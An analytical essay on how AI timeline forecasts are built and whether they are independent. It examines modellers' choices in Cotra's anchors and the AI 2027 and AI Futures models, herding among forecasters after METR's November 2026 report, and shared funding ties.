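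The evidence is weaker for algorithmic progress, the input that both Cotra and Davidson got wrong. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from improvements in models that training computation doesn't explain. Using METR's time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37 times. Epoch AI's figure is similar, at 3.0. If computation grows 3.6 times a year, the illustrative twelve orders of magnitude would take 14 years at the low end of that interval and about 6 at the high end. Every model that uses such a rate is subject to this uncertainty, even if its published range doesn't include it.

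Even a perfect measurement of past growth wouldn't settle how fast computation and algorithms will improve in the 2030s. Forecasters have to project that, mostly from the same few years of data, so five models that agree on the speed of future growth may provide little more evidence than one. When the compute-based models agree on the requirement, they give one another some support, because they base their estimates variously on the brain, scaling laws and test results. But this evidence has begun to overlap too. The AI Futures Project now uses METR's results to set the requirement, and Crox lowered Davidson's partly because of how well AI did on another METR benchmark.

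## How far do modellers' own choices set the answer?

Two models that share no data can still give the same date because their builders made similar choices. A timeline modeller has to decide how much weight to give each estimate, what curve to draw through past results, how capable an AI must be to count as reaching the milestone, and how far to correct a measurement that looks wrong. When these choices, known as the modeller's degrees of freedom, allow a wider range of defensible dates, the published date may depend more on what the modeller already believed.

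### Cotra's adjustment and Yudkowsky's objection

Cotra's most visible choice was how to weight her anchors, which span thirteen powers of ten. Effective compute would take about 23 years to grow that much at the rate her inputs implied, so a modeller who trusted only the lowest anchor would get a date more than two decades earlier than one who trusted only the highest. In practice the weights mattered much less, because the low and high anchors roughly cancelled out.

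Cotra's adjustment to algorithmic progress was harder to notice. Hernandez and Brown's halving time was 16 months, and an older study of six fields suggested 13 to 36 months. Cotra lengthened it to two to three years, partly because a transformative model may need progress on several problems at once, such as vision and language. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* records her warning that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step.

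Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expected earlier dates, thought this sort of freedom made the result worthless. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents the objection as a dialogue with an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky points out that forecasters have tended to put strong AI thirty years from the time of writing, and that Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050. When the spokesman brings up the rate of algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" (inputs that the evidence doesn't fix) let the model hit thirty years so exactly. He suspected that they had been chosen by a feeling for what sounds reasonable.

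Cotra's use of several anchors didn't reassure him either. He wrote that "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you". Suppose somebody's prediction of when the cleverest person alive will be able to destroy the world depends on the IQ required. If nobody has any idea what that IQ is, estimating it in five ways and averaging the results is no better than estimating it once.

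The spokesman in the dialogue fairly replies that a sound method might have pointed to 2050 in any year, and that Cotra merely happened to try it in 2020. Applying the method to data from earlier years would test this, but Yudkowsky didn't trust such checks, because a modeller who knows how things turned out can pick the trends that would have worked. Not everyone who relied on the report arrived at thirty years, though, since Karnofsky's median was about 2060, nearly forty years away. In the earlier illustration with twelve orders of magnitude, keeping Hernandez and Brown's rate makes the date only four years earlier, so Cotra's adjustment can't have produced the thirty years by itself.

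Later events fit Yudkowsky's suspicion but don't prove it. The input that Cotra adjusted by judgement turned out to be the least accurate. A prior belief about the date could have caused that error, but so could a lack of evidence. Cotra did explain how she chose the figure, so later modellers could replace it with a better one.

### The curve behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a model of when a company would develop a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon until it reached a threshold. Eli Lifland set the threshold at ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half, one-eightieth as long.

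They also had to choose a curve. Each gave 40% to 45% of the weight to an exponential curve, on which every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long. They gave the same weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

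On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The computational physicist and blogger titotal objected that this happens however short the starting horizon is. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) reports that a Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

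The curve can also hide disagreement about the threshold. The table below shows how long it takes to reach each forecaster's threshold from a 15-minute horizon, counting 167 working hours in a month. It leaves out the model's later adjustments, such as the allowance for AI speeding up its own development.

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold, 1.5 months | Lifland's threshold, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
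| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

The disagreement about the threshold moves the forecast date by 28 months on the exponential curve but by only eight on the superexponential curve. Two people with completely different ideas of what a superhuman coder requires could publish similar dates because they had both picked the superexponential curve.

The forecasters couldn't tell from METR's data which curve to pick. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points then available, and they fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite horizon and the other only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible rationale, without endorsing any of them. METR's own exponential trend reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. The most aggressive curve reached both in mid-2026,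 and one that levelled off never reached either. The curves used in the *AI 2027* model fitted the past worse than titotal's two. The model also implied that AI tools had sped up AI research since 2022 by much more than Jurkovic believed.

The AI Futures Project accepted part of this in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). It fixed the errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and added a few smaller corrections of its own. With Lifland's settings, the time-horizon method's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. One bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the change in the median. The group also agreed that many different curves fit the data.

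It still defended the superexponential curve, and even said it had given the curve too little weight. Its main argument doesn't depend on past results. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Long tasks also require many of the same skills. An AI that can plan and catch its own mistakes well enough for a thousand-year project needs few extra skills for a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may mean learning many unrelated skills.

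This is a good reason to expect the trend to speed up eventually, but it doesn't show when, which a timeline model has to specify. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought that titotal went too far in places in demanding that models match past data. He has a point, since a poor fit to the past doesn't refute an argument about what AI will do later. But if past data can't determine the shape of the curve, the forecaster has to choose it using judgement. Lifland similarly named the shape of the curve and the threshold as the two biggest limitations of forecasting with time horizons in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

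In December 2025 the group replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which relates time horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time. It made the change because investment and hiring can't keep growing at their recent pace, while AI may start to speed up research, so a year in 2030 may bring more or less progress than a year in 2025. The forecaster still chooses the threshold and how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier. If each doubling takes 1% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last, sixteen doublings take about 15 times as many as the first alone. If each takes 10% fewer, sixteen take about eight times as many. Lifland now gives 90% of the weight to some kind of superexponential growth, up from 45% in the old model.

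The threshold is also still a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo and colleagues report in their first update of 2026 that he cut the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential trend with his doubling time of four months, that cut brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the 18-month shift in his median. The same model's test results also went into his estimate of the trend, so one release moved his date in two ways.

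### Three methods, one date

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wanted a way to forecast the Automated Coder that didn't depend on a time-horizon threshold, because they weren't sure that any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone. They added methods based on coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) and on the leading AI developer's revenue.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods, given his inputs, had "independently" produced nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without first working out what dates they would produce, and he took the match as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

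The methods use different kinds of data. Time horizons come from METR's tests, uplift estimates come largely from engineers' own reports, and revenue comes from customers. A flaw in METR's tasks would not change what Anthropic's customers pay. The agreement between their results is therefore some evidence about how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, which is the quantity each method is used to set.

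The match doesn't test the growth projections, because all three methods share them. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, noted that the group hadn't updated the underlying data since the previous December, and that he had since come to expect more investment in AI. The model also brings the dates for different requirements closer together, because it assumes that AI will speed up research as it gets closer to automating coding. The last few steps then take less time, so a disagreement about how many steps remain has less effect on the forecast date.

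The revenue method included a large adjustment based on judgement. Lifland and colleagues first related revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. They then guessed how much revenue the leading company would have when it reached the milestone. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected this to slow soon, so their median estimates of current growth were only five- to sevenfold a year. Each further tenfold increase takes 12 months at the old rate, 14 months at sevenfold growth and 17 months at fivefold. Some slowdown is reasonable, because revenue can't grow tenfold every year for long. But the data didn't determine its size, and a different guess about it would have moved the revenue date away from the other two.

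Kokotajlo also compared *AI 2027* with what had happened since its publication. He judged that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60%, the date would be early 2028. He called this another interesting convergence. But according to AXRP's interview with Lifland, the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's own median when the group began writing. The comparison therefore stretches one of his earlier forecasts to match the observed pace. That pace is real evidence, although the group's estimates of it ranged from 70% to 90% depending on which predictions it counted and how it averaged them.

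The three forecasters used the same model and the same three methods, yet their medians differed by more than two years, from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland. Some of that gap comes from adjustments they made after running the model. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident and one month earlier. By comparison, changing the method hardly affected Kokotajlo's date.

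### Working through the uplift method

Lifland and colleagues also published a simple version of the uplift method that anyone can check by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives engineers no help, so the method follows the excess above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift now, U is the uplift at the milestone, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 for d. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the milestone in May 2028.

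Kokotajlo had a lot of room in choosing these numbers. He put the current uplift at 2, between the 1.04 to 1.2 found in a METR study and the average of 4 from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026. METR thought its own result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study.

The doubling time was harder to estimate. In seven months, the uplift reported by Anthropic's employees had risen from 1.25 to 4. The excess over 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of the rise came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for it gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a steady exaggeration would affect the level much more than the doubling time. Kokotajlo nevertheless used five months, partly because he deferred to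 Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who felt that progress was slower.

The table shows how the date changes with these inputs. The uplift of 32 comes from the full AI Futures Model, at the milestone in its median case. The 3.6-month doubling time is another of Kokotajlo's readings of the survey, and the seven-month time is a slower rate for comparison.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at milestone | Automated Coder |
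|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | February 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 20 | June 2027 |
| 1.2 | 7 months | 20 | June 2030 |

The threshold matters less here than it did for time horizons. Even an uplift of 100 at the milestone would delay the date by only a year, which supports the group's preference for this method. But the other two inputs can move the date over a three-year range. Kokotajlo's deference to his colleagues alone shifts it by about six months. Deferring was reasonable, since they know the subject well, but it means that his uplift date partly reflects their opinions.

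With this much freedom, a close match is unlikely to be pure luck. If three dates could each fall anywhere in a three-year window, all of them would land within six months of one another only about 7% of the time. One possible explanation is that the methods correctly identified how capable an Automated Coder must be. Another is that the person choosing the inputs already expected a certain answer. Kokotajlo's published median before the August update was mid-2028, and his inputs to the simple uplift model gave May 2028. We would expect this match if his earlier forecast influenced his choices, but also if the earlier forecast was good.

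Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and said they had done their best not to look at the results while choosing inputs. But they disclosed that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs. This may have affected Kokotajlo's forecast as well, because he had deferred partly to Lifland on the doubling time.

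Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence is easier to defend than his word "independently". If the errors of the three methods had a correlation of 0.6, for example, the methods together would provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. That would justify a slightly narrower forecast, but only with respect to errors that don't come from the model's shared projections.

### What would make the match more convincing?

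Choosing inputs without seeing the results would help rule out the influence of an expected answer. Forecasters could commit to their inputs in writing before anyone ran the model, or a colleague could add a secret number of months to every result until the inputs were final. Lifland tried something similar when he set the superexponential curve. He first asked himself how much harder one increase in time horizon was than another, without working out what his answers implied for the curve. But blinding is less effective in a model as simple as the uplift calculation, because anyone can see that about four doublings at five months each will take a little under two years. It also can't make forecasters forget the dates they have already published. Software engineers with no published timeline could choose some of the inputs instead, such as the uplift at which a company would rather lose its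 engineers than its AI.

Having separate teams make the modelling choices would test whether the answer depends on who makes them. The *AI 2027* group partly did this in 2025, when it asked forecasters at the company FutureSearch to choose their own inputs for its preferred model. Their median was 2032, compared with 2027 and 2028 for the group's own forecasters. But everyone used the same equations, so the exercise couldn't reveal a mistake in them. In a stronger test, one team would get METR's results, another the uplift surveys and a third the revenue figures, and each would build its own model without seeing the others' work. If their dates matched, neither a shared model nor one person's expectations could explain the agreement.

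Sensitivity tests, which vary the inputs and report how the date changes, are the easiest of these improvements to make. The AI Futures Project already lets visitors to its website change the inputs. However, a test can make a forecast look more robust than it is if it leaves out values that would change the result. The second method in *AI 2027* began by predicting when AI would match the best human score, about 1.5, on a set of machine-learning research tasks called RE-Bench. The group fitted a curve to AI scores, assuming they would level off at 2.0, and reported that any ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 gave much the same forecast. As titotal pointed out, every ceiling in that range is above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never match the best human. The simulation didn't use the curve anyway. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand, and Lifland told titotal that the curve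 had only "informed" them.

The most useful test of the August match would vary the inputs to all three methods and record how often their dates stayed close. If the dates stayed close even with inputs nobody believes, the structure of the model would be producing the agreement. If they diverged easily, the match would be more impressive, provided nobody had seen the results before choosing the inputs.

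## Do forecasters copy one another's published dates?

The AI Futures Project's three forecasters could read one another's numbers, and nearly everyone else who forecasts AI can read them too. Suppose a forecaster expects transformative AI in 2045, then changes the date to 2038 a week after a well-known researcher publishes a date of 2030. The published date may have acted as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

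The forecaster may instead have deferred on purpose, after deciding that the researcher knew more. Or the published date may have made no difference, because both people were reacting to the same news. Something like this happened in early 2026, when Ajeya Cotra and Kokotajlo both revised their forecasts towards faster progress and cited Claude Opus 4.6 as one reason. They could have done this without copying each other. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, while in January Cotra had guessed that the best AI would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. But METR's 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so an error in its estimate could have misled both forecasters.

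Deference is harder to judge because it can improve one forecast and still make a group of forecasts less useful. If two forecasters have independent errors, typically of 10 years, and one moves halfway to the other's date, the typical error of the one who moves falls to about 7 years. The typical gap between their dates also halves, from 14 years to 7, which makes them seem to agree much more closely. But the typical error of their average rises from 7.1 years to 7.9, because the evidence of the forecaster who didn't move now gets three-quarters of the weight.

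### How a crowd can end up following two people

The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) how sensible people can come to ignore their own evidence. For example, people might take turns announcing whether AI will reach some milestone by 2040. Each person has a private clue that is right 60% of the time, and hears the earlier announcements but not the clues behind them.

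1. The first person has only one clue and follows it, so everyone can tell what it was.
2. The second person agrees if the second clue matches. If it conflicts, the evidence is balanced, and this person tosses a coin.
3. If the first two both say yes, their answers outweigh a single contrary clue. The third person therefore says yes whatever the third clue was.
4. The fourth person realises that the third answer revealed nothing, and so is in the same position as the third. Everyone after that says yes as well.

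With these clues, the line settles on the wrong answer about 37% of the time, no matter how many people join it. If 101 people voted without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. A modest piece of public evidence can also overturn a cascade, because later people know that the consensus rests on very little evidence.

The model depends on announcements that hide most of what people know. A forecaster who publishes a probability of 55% reveals doubt that a plain yes would conceal, so people who publish full distributions should be less prone to cascades. But readers often remember only "AI by 2027", and even full distributions don't prevent double counting. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studies people who assume that everyone before them relied only on their own evidence. If forecasters assume this and add all the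 earlier forecasts to their own evidence, the third forecaster counts the first one's evidence twice, the fourth counts it four times and the fifth eight times. The group therefore becomes very confident without learning much.

### What happens when people see other estimates

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of seeing other people's answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, to estimate facts about Switzerland such as its population density and the length of its border with Italy. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some groups saw nothing, some saw the group's average and some saw everyone's estimates.

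In the groups that saw other estimates, the answers moved closer together, but their combined answer did not reliably get closer to the truth. Sometimes the range shrank until the truth lay near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident. A government adviser who saw only the final round would have seen a tight cluster of confident estimates, with no way to tell that copying had produced it.

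Later experiments found conditions in which social influence makes group estimates more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, put more than a thousand people into online networks. When everybody had the same number of contacts, the group average became more accurate, because the people who were furthest off tended to revise the most. When one person was connected to all the others, the group moved toward that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) had a live crowd of 5,180 people discuss general-knowledge questions in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual guesses.

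Discussion can therefore spread good arguments as well as numbers. AI forecasters publish long explanations and criticise one another's models, but a few sources, such as METR and the AI Futures Project, reach nearly all of them. These experiments also used questions with known answers. People who were badly wrong about the length of a border may have sensed that they were guessing, but it isn't clear that people who are badly wrong about transformative AI sense this too.

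### Do platforms and markets follow published timelines?

The Metaculus median has not followed the best-known timelines as closely as it should have if users simply copied them. It moved toward Cotra's date of about 2050 but then went twenty years past it. *AI 2027* attracted far more attention than her report, but in the ten months after *AI 2027* appeared, the median moved to a date three years later.

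This is good evidence against simple copying of a headline date, but it doesn't rule out subtler influence. In 2025, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project both moved their dates later, and in 2026 both moved them earlier. Metaculus may have been following the AI Futures Project, or both may have been responding to the same model releases.

The survey of AI researchers gives a cleaner comparison, because respondents don't see one another's answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the survey's 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The researchers may have read published timelines, but they weren't shown a crowd median, as Metaculus users usually are. A large shift on Metaculus after a major release is therefore not enough to show herding, since people who answered privately made a comparable shift.

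Forecasters can also resist estimates they have good reason to consider. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading each other. At the end, the experts' median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The question was about risk rather than dates, but the result suggests that people with settled views don't converge just because they have seen another group's estimate.

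Traders can profit by correcting copied errors in a market price, but for distant dates the profit is too small to attract them. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2045, and safe bonds return 4% a year. A dollar paid in 19 years is worth about 47 cents now, so a trader who gives the event a 40% chance would buy the contract only below 19 cents. The trader would bet against it only if the contract cost more than about 72 cents, because only then would the opposing bet cost less than 28 cents. At any price in between, bonds are the better investment, so the trader has no reason to correct the price. If the contract paid out in one year, that range would be only 38 to 42 cents.

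Some markets pay interest on the money that traders tie up, which removes much of this problem. Traders can also sell before the contract pays out, but they profit only if other traders have come to share their view by then. That rewards them for predicting opinion about AI, which a copied number influences. A long-dated market price near a famous forecast is therefore weak evidence that informed traders have checked the forecast.

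### The METR report of November 2026

In November 2026, several forecasters shortened their timelines within about two weeks of one another. On 5 November, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

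Most readers could not check the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

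The main public measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations METR offered for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

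How surprising the report was depends heavily on whether the figure is 1.9 or 1.4. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, 1.4 implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. That is near the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, 1.15 to 1.3, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The main estimate of 1.9 implies a factor of 1.7, which the August model of Lifland and colleagues had almost ruled out.

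### Who relied on what

Lifland and colleagues published their new dates five days after the report and said the report was the biggest reason for the change. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

They supported the move to 2027 with several methods. Extrapolating the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027. Their existing model, restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave February 2027. A trend in how much AI helps research for each point on the capabilities index gave July or December 2027. All these calculations use METR's estimate or the same acceleration, so an error in the measured pace would affect them all.

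Two other methods depend less on METR's estimate. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Both dates are still earlier than Kokotajlo's August median, so discarding METR's estimate of the pace wouldn't return the forecast to that date. But both methods use information from Anthropic, and none of the five methods would reveal a problem peculiar to that company.

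Other people reached their new forecasts by different routes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a "strong update" toward earlier dates if METR's findings could be taken at face value. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and now expected it by 2030. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cited METR, figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the speed at which AI had begun to solve famous mathematical problems. He had been changing his mind for three months, so METR's report can't have caused the whole shift.

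In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. The interview also discusses METR's finding, and Mowshowitz counts Christiano's predictions among the reactions to the report. A day after the interview, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that it had added to his reasons for shortening his own timelines. He explained that Christiano's record gave his words "considerable weight". Häggström was openly deferring to a well-informed person, which was reasonable, but anyone who counts the two men as separate confirmations counts part of Christiano's judgement twice.

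Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months and he had already believed them. In late November, Kokotajlo discussed timelines with Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil doubted that better AI could keep accelerating research without more computation, and a measurement of the current pace does not settle whether it can.

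The blogger Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argued that people were updating too quickly.

| Forecaster | Earlier view | View in November 2026 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Kokotajlo, the earliest, gave 50% for a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | Likely in 2027 | METR's report, with other data from Anthropic |
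| Patel | Superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away | By 2030 | METR, company figures, results in mathematics |
| Davidson | Less speed-up from AI than METR found | Full automation of AI research sooner, no year given | METR's report |
| Häggström | Already shortening his timelines | Major changes possible within months | Recent events and Christiano's interview |
| Mowshowitz | Had already moved earlier | Slightly under 50% for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Mostly earlier statements by the companies |
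| Tadepalli | Largely endorsed METR's findings | Superintelligence unlikely in 2027 | OpenAI survey, computation, Google DeepMind's progress |
| Erdil | Remote work fully automated in 2045 | Full automation in 2040 | Doubts about a feedback loop in software |

The differences are smaller than the summaries suggest. Kokotajlo told Patel that the full automation of AI research was only "slightly more likely than not in 2027". He and Mowshowitz may be just a few percentage points apart, although he forecasts the milestone for 2027 and Mowshowitz doesn't. Likewise, a modest change in probability could move a whole group from "probably not 2027" to agreeing on 2027.

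### Many confirmations or one?

People who take METR's report at face value will shorten their timelines whether or not its estimate is correct. Even ten such revisions therefore add almost no evidence that the estimate is correct beyond what the report itself provides.

Some readers did add evidence by checking the estimate against other information. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from training computation as well as better algorithms, so if only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises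 the requirement to perhaps ten times. This is close to the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff had informally reported.

Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so her essay tests only its public claims. The test is also weaker than it looks. Tadepalli points out that he and Cotra both used the twelvefold figure in their explainers, though it came from Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. He also considered a sevenfold speed-up. Doubling a team doesn't double its output, and on his assumptions one researcher working seven times as fast is worth about 49 at normal speed. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

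Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic expanded the computing power available for experiments, because more productive researchers can use more of it. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI, which would account for roughly a quarter of the extra speed that METR measured. Google DeepMind had caught up on public benchmarks, although its reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that AI help is not yet decisive.

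OpenAI's survey and Google DeepMind's results are useful because they come from other companies, so a fault in Anthropic's figures wouldn't affect them. They don't refute METR's estimate, because OpenAI's researchers may be getting less from AI than Anthropic's, and a hypothetical trade is a strange thing to ask an engineer about. METR also saw evidence that its critics haven't. Still, the public evidence from outside Anthropic supports the estimate less strongly than the number of people who accepted it suggests.

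The November revisions therefore count as one important piece of evidence, plus smaller ones from Patel's mathematical examples and Anthropic's separate measures of automation. They don't look like a strict cascade, because people published their reasons and the dissenters acted on their own evidence. Tadepalli's reversal fits the theory's prediction that new public evidence can change minds quickly when a consensus rests on little evidence. The published revisions may also be a biased sample, since people who read the report and didn't change their forecasts had less reason to write about it.

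### What would separate copying from shared news?

Forecasts with exact times would help show whether forecasters were copying one another or responding to the same report. METR's report came out on 5 November, the AI Futures Project's dates on 10 November and Christiano's interview on 16 November. If people were responding to the report, most of the changes should have come in the first few days, whereas if they were following other forecasters, there should have been more changes after the later dates. Metaculus records when each user changes a forecast, so its data could show this, although other news in the same fortnight would make the pattern harder to see. Individual users' forecasts would be better evidence than the published median, which gives recent forecasts extra weight and can move when only the most active users revise.

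The direction in which forecasters revise their dates helps show whether they are copying or responding to the same news. News of faster progress should make nearly everyone's date earlier, whereas copying should move dates toward the published one. If forecasters are copying the AI Futures Project's forecast, someone who expected the milestone before 2027 should move their date later after reading it.

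A randomised experiment would answer the question better than either. Researchers could record a few hundred people's forecasts in private, give everyone METR's report, and show half of them the AI Futures Project's dates as well. Any extra change in that half's forecasts would come from the dates. If forecasts typically vary by eight years around their average, 250 people in each half would give the experiment about an 80% chance of detecting a two-year shift towards the published dates. A third group could see the dates along with the reasons behind them, to separate persuasion from anchoring.

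Forecasters could also say in advance how far they would move their dates if METR's figure turned out to be 1.4 instead of 1.9. If all of them would return to their August dates, their agreement depends on a single measurement. Replicating that measurement would then be far more useful than another round of forecasts. A different team with the same access to OpenAI or Google DeepMind could find out whether progress has accelerated there too.

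## Are the forecasts made by the same circle of people?

Forecasters who have never seen each other's predictions can still make the same mistake if they learned about AI from the same essays, colleagues and employers. Many of the people who made the best-known timelines have such ties, and much of the evidence of these ties is public.

### Who funded, wrote and reviewed the forecasts

Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, is the most common link between the forecasts. His 2021 table cited nine pieces of research, and Simon and Vasco's *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* counted six of them as coming from Open Philanthropy.

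The foundation also supported other groups that publish forecasts. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) records a $5.5 million grant to Metaculus, made on the foundation's recommendation. Good Ventures lists another $3 million for Metaculus in 2023, and Open Philanthropy lists $2.75 million in 2024. Epoch AI has received four grants totaling about $13.2 million, the first recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support* (2022) and the last in Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute received $6.3 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* (2022).

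Individuals connect the groups too. Cotra now works at METR, which began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Eli Lifland forecast with Samotsvety before he worked on the AI Futures Project's models. Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus $100,000 for work on forecasting machine learning, on the recommendation of the researcher Carl Shulman. In 2023 Cotra said she probably gave Shulman's views on timelines more weight than anyone else's.

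If employment or funding determined a forecaster's date, the forecasts with ties to Open Philanthropy should be close together. They weren't.

| Forecast | Tie to Open Philanthropy | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2022 | $11.25 million in grants, 2022 to 2024 | General AI | 2040 |
| Biological anchors | Cotra wrote it for the foundation | Developers can afford to train a transformative model | about 2050 |
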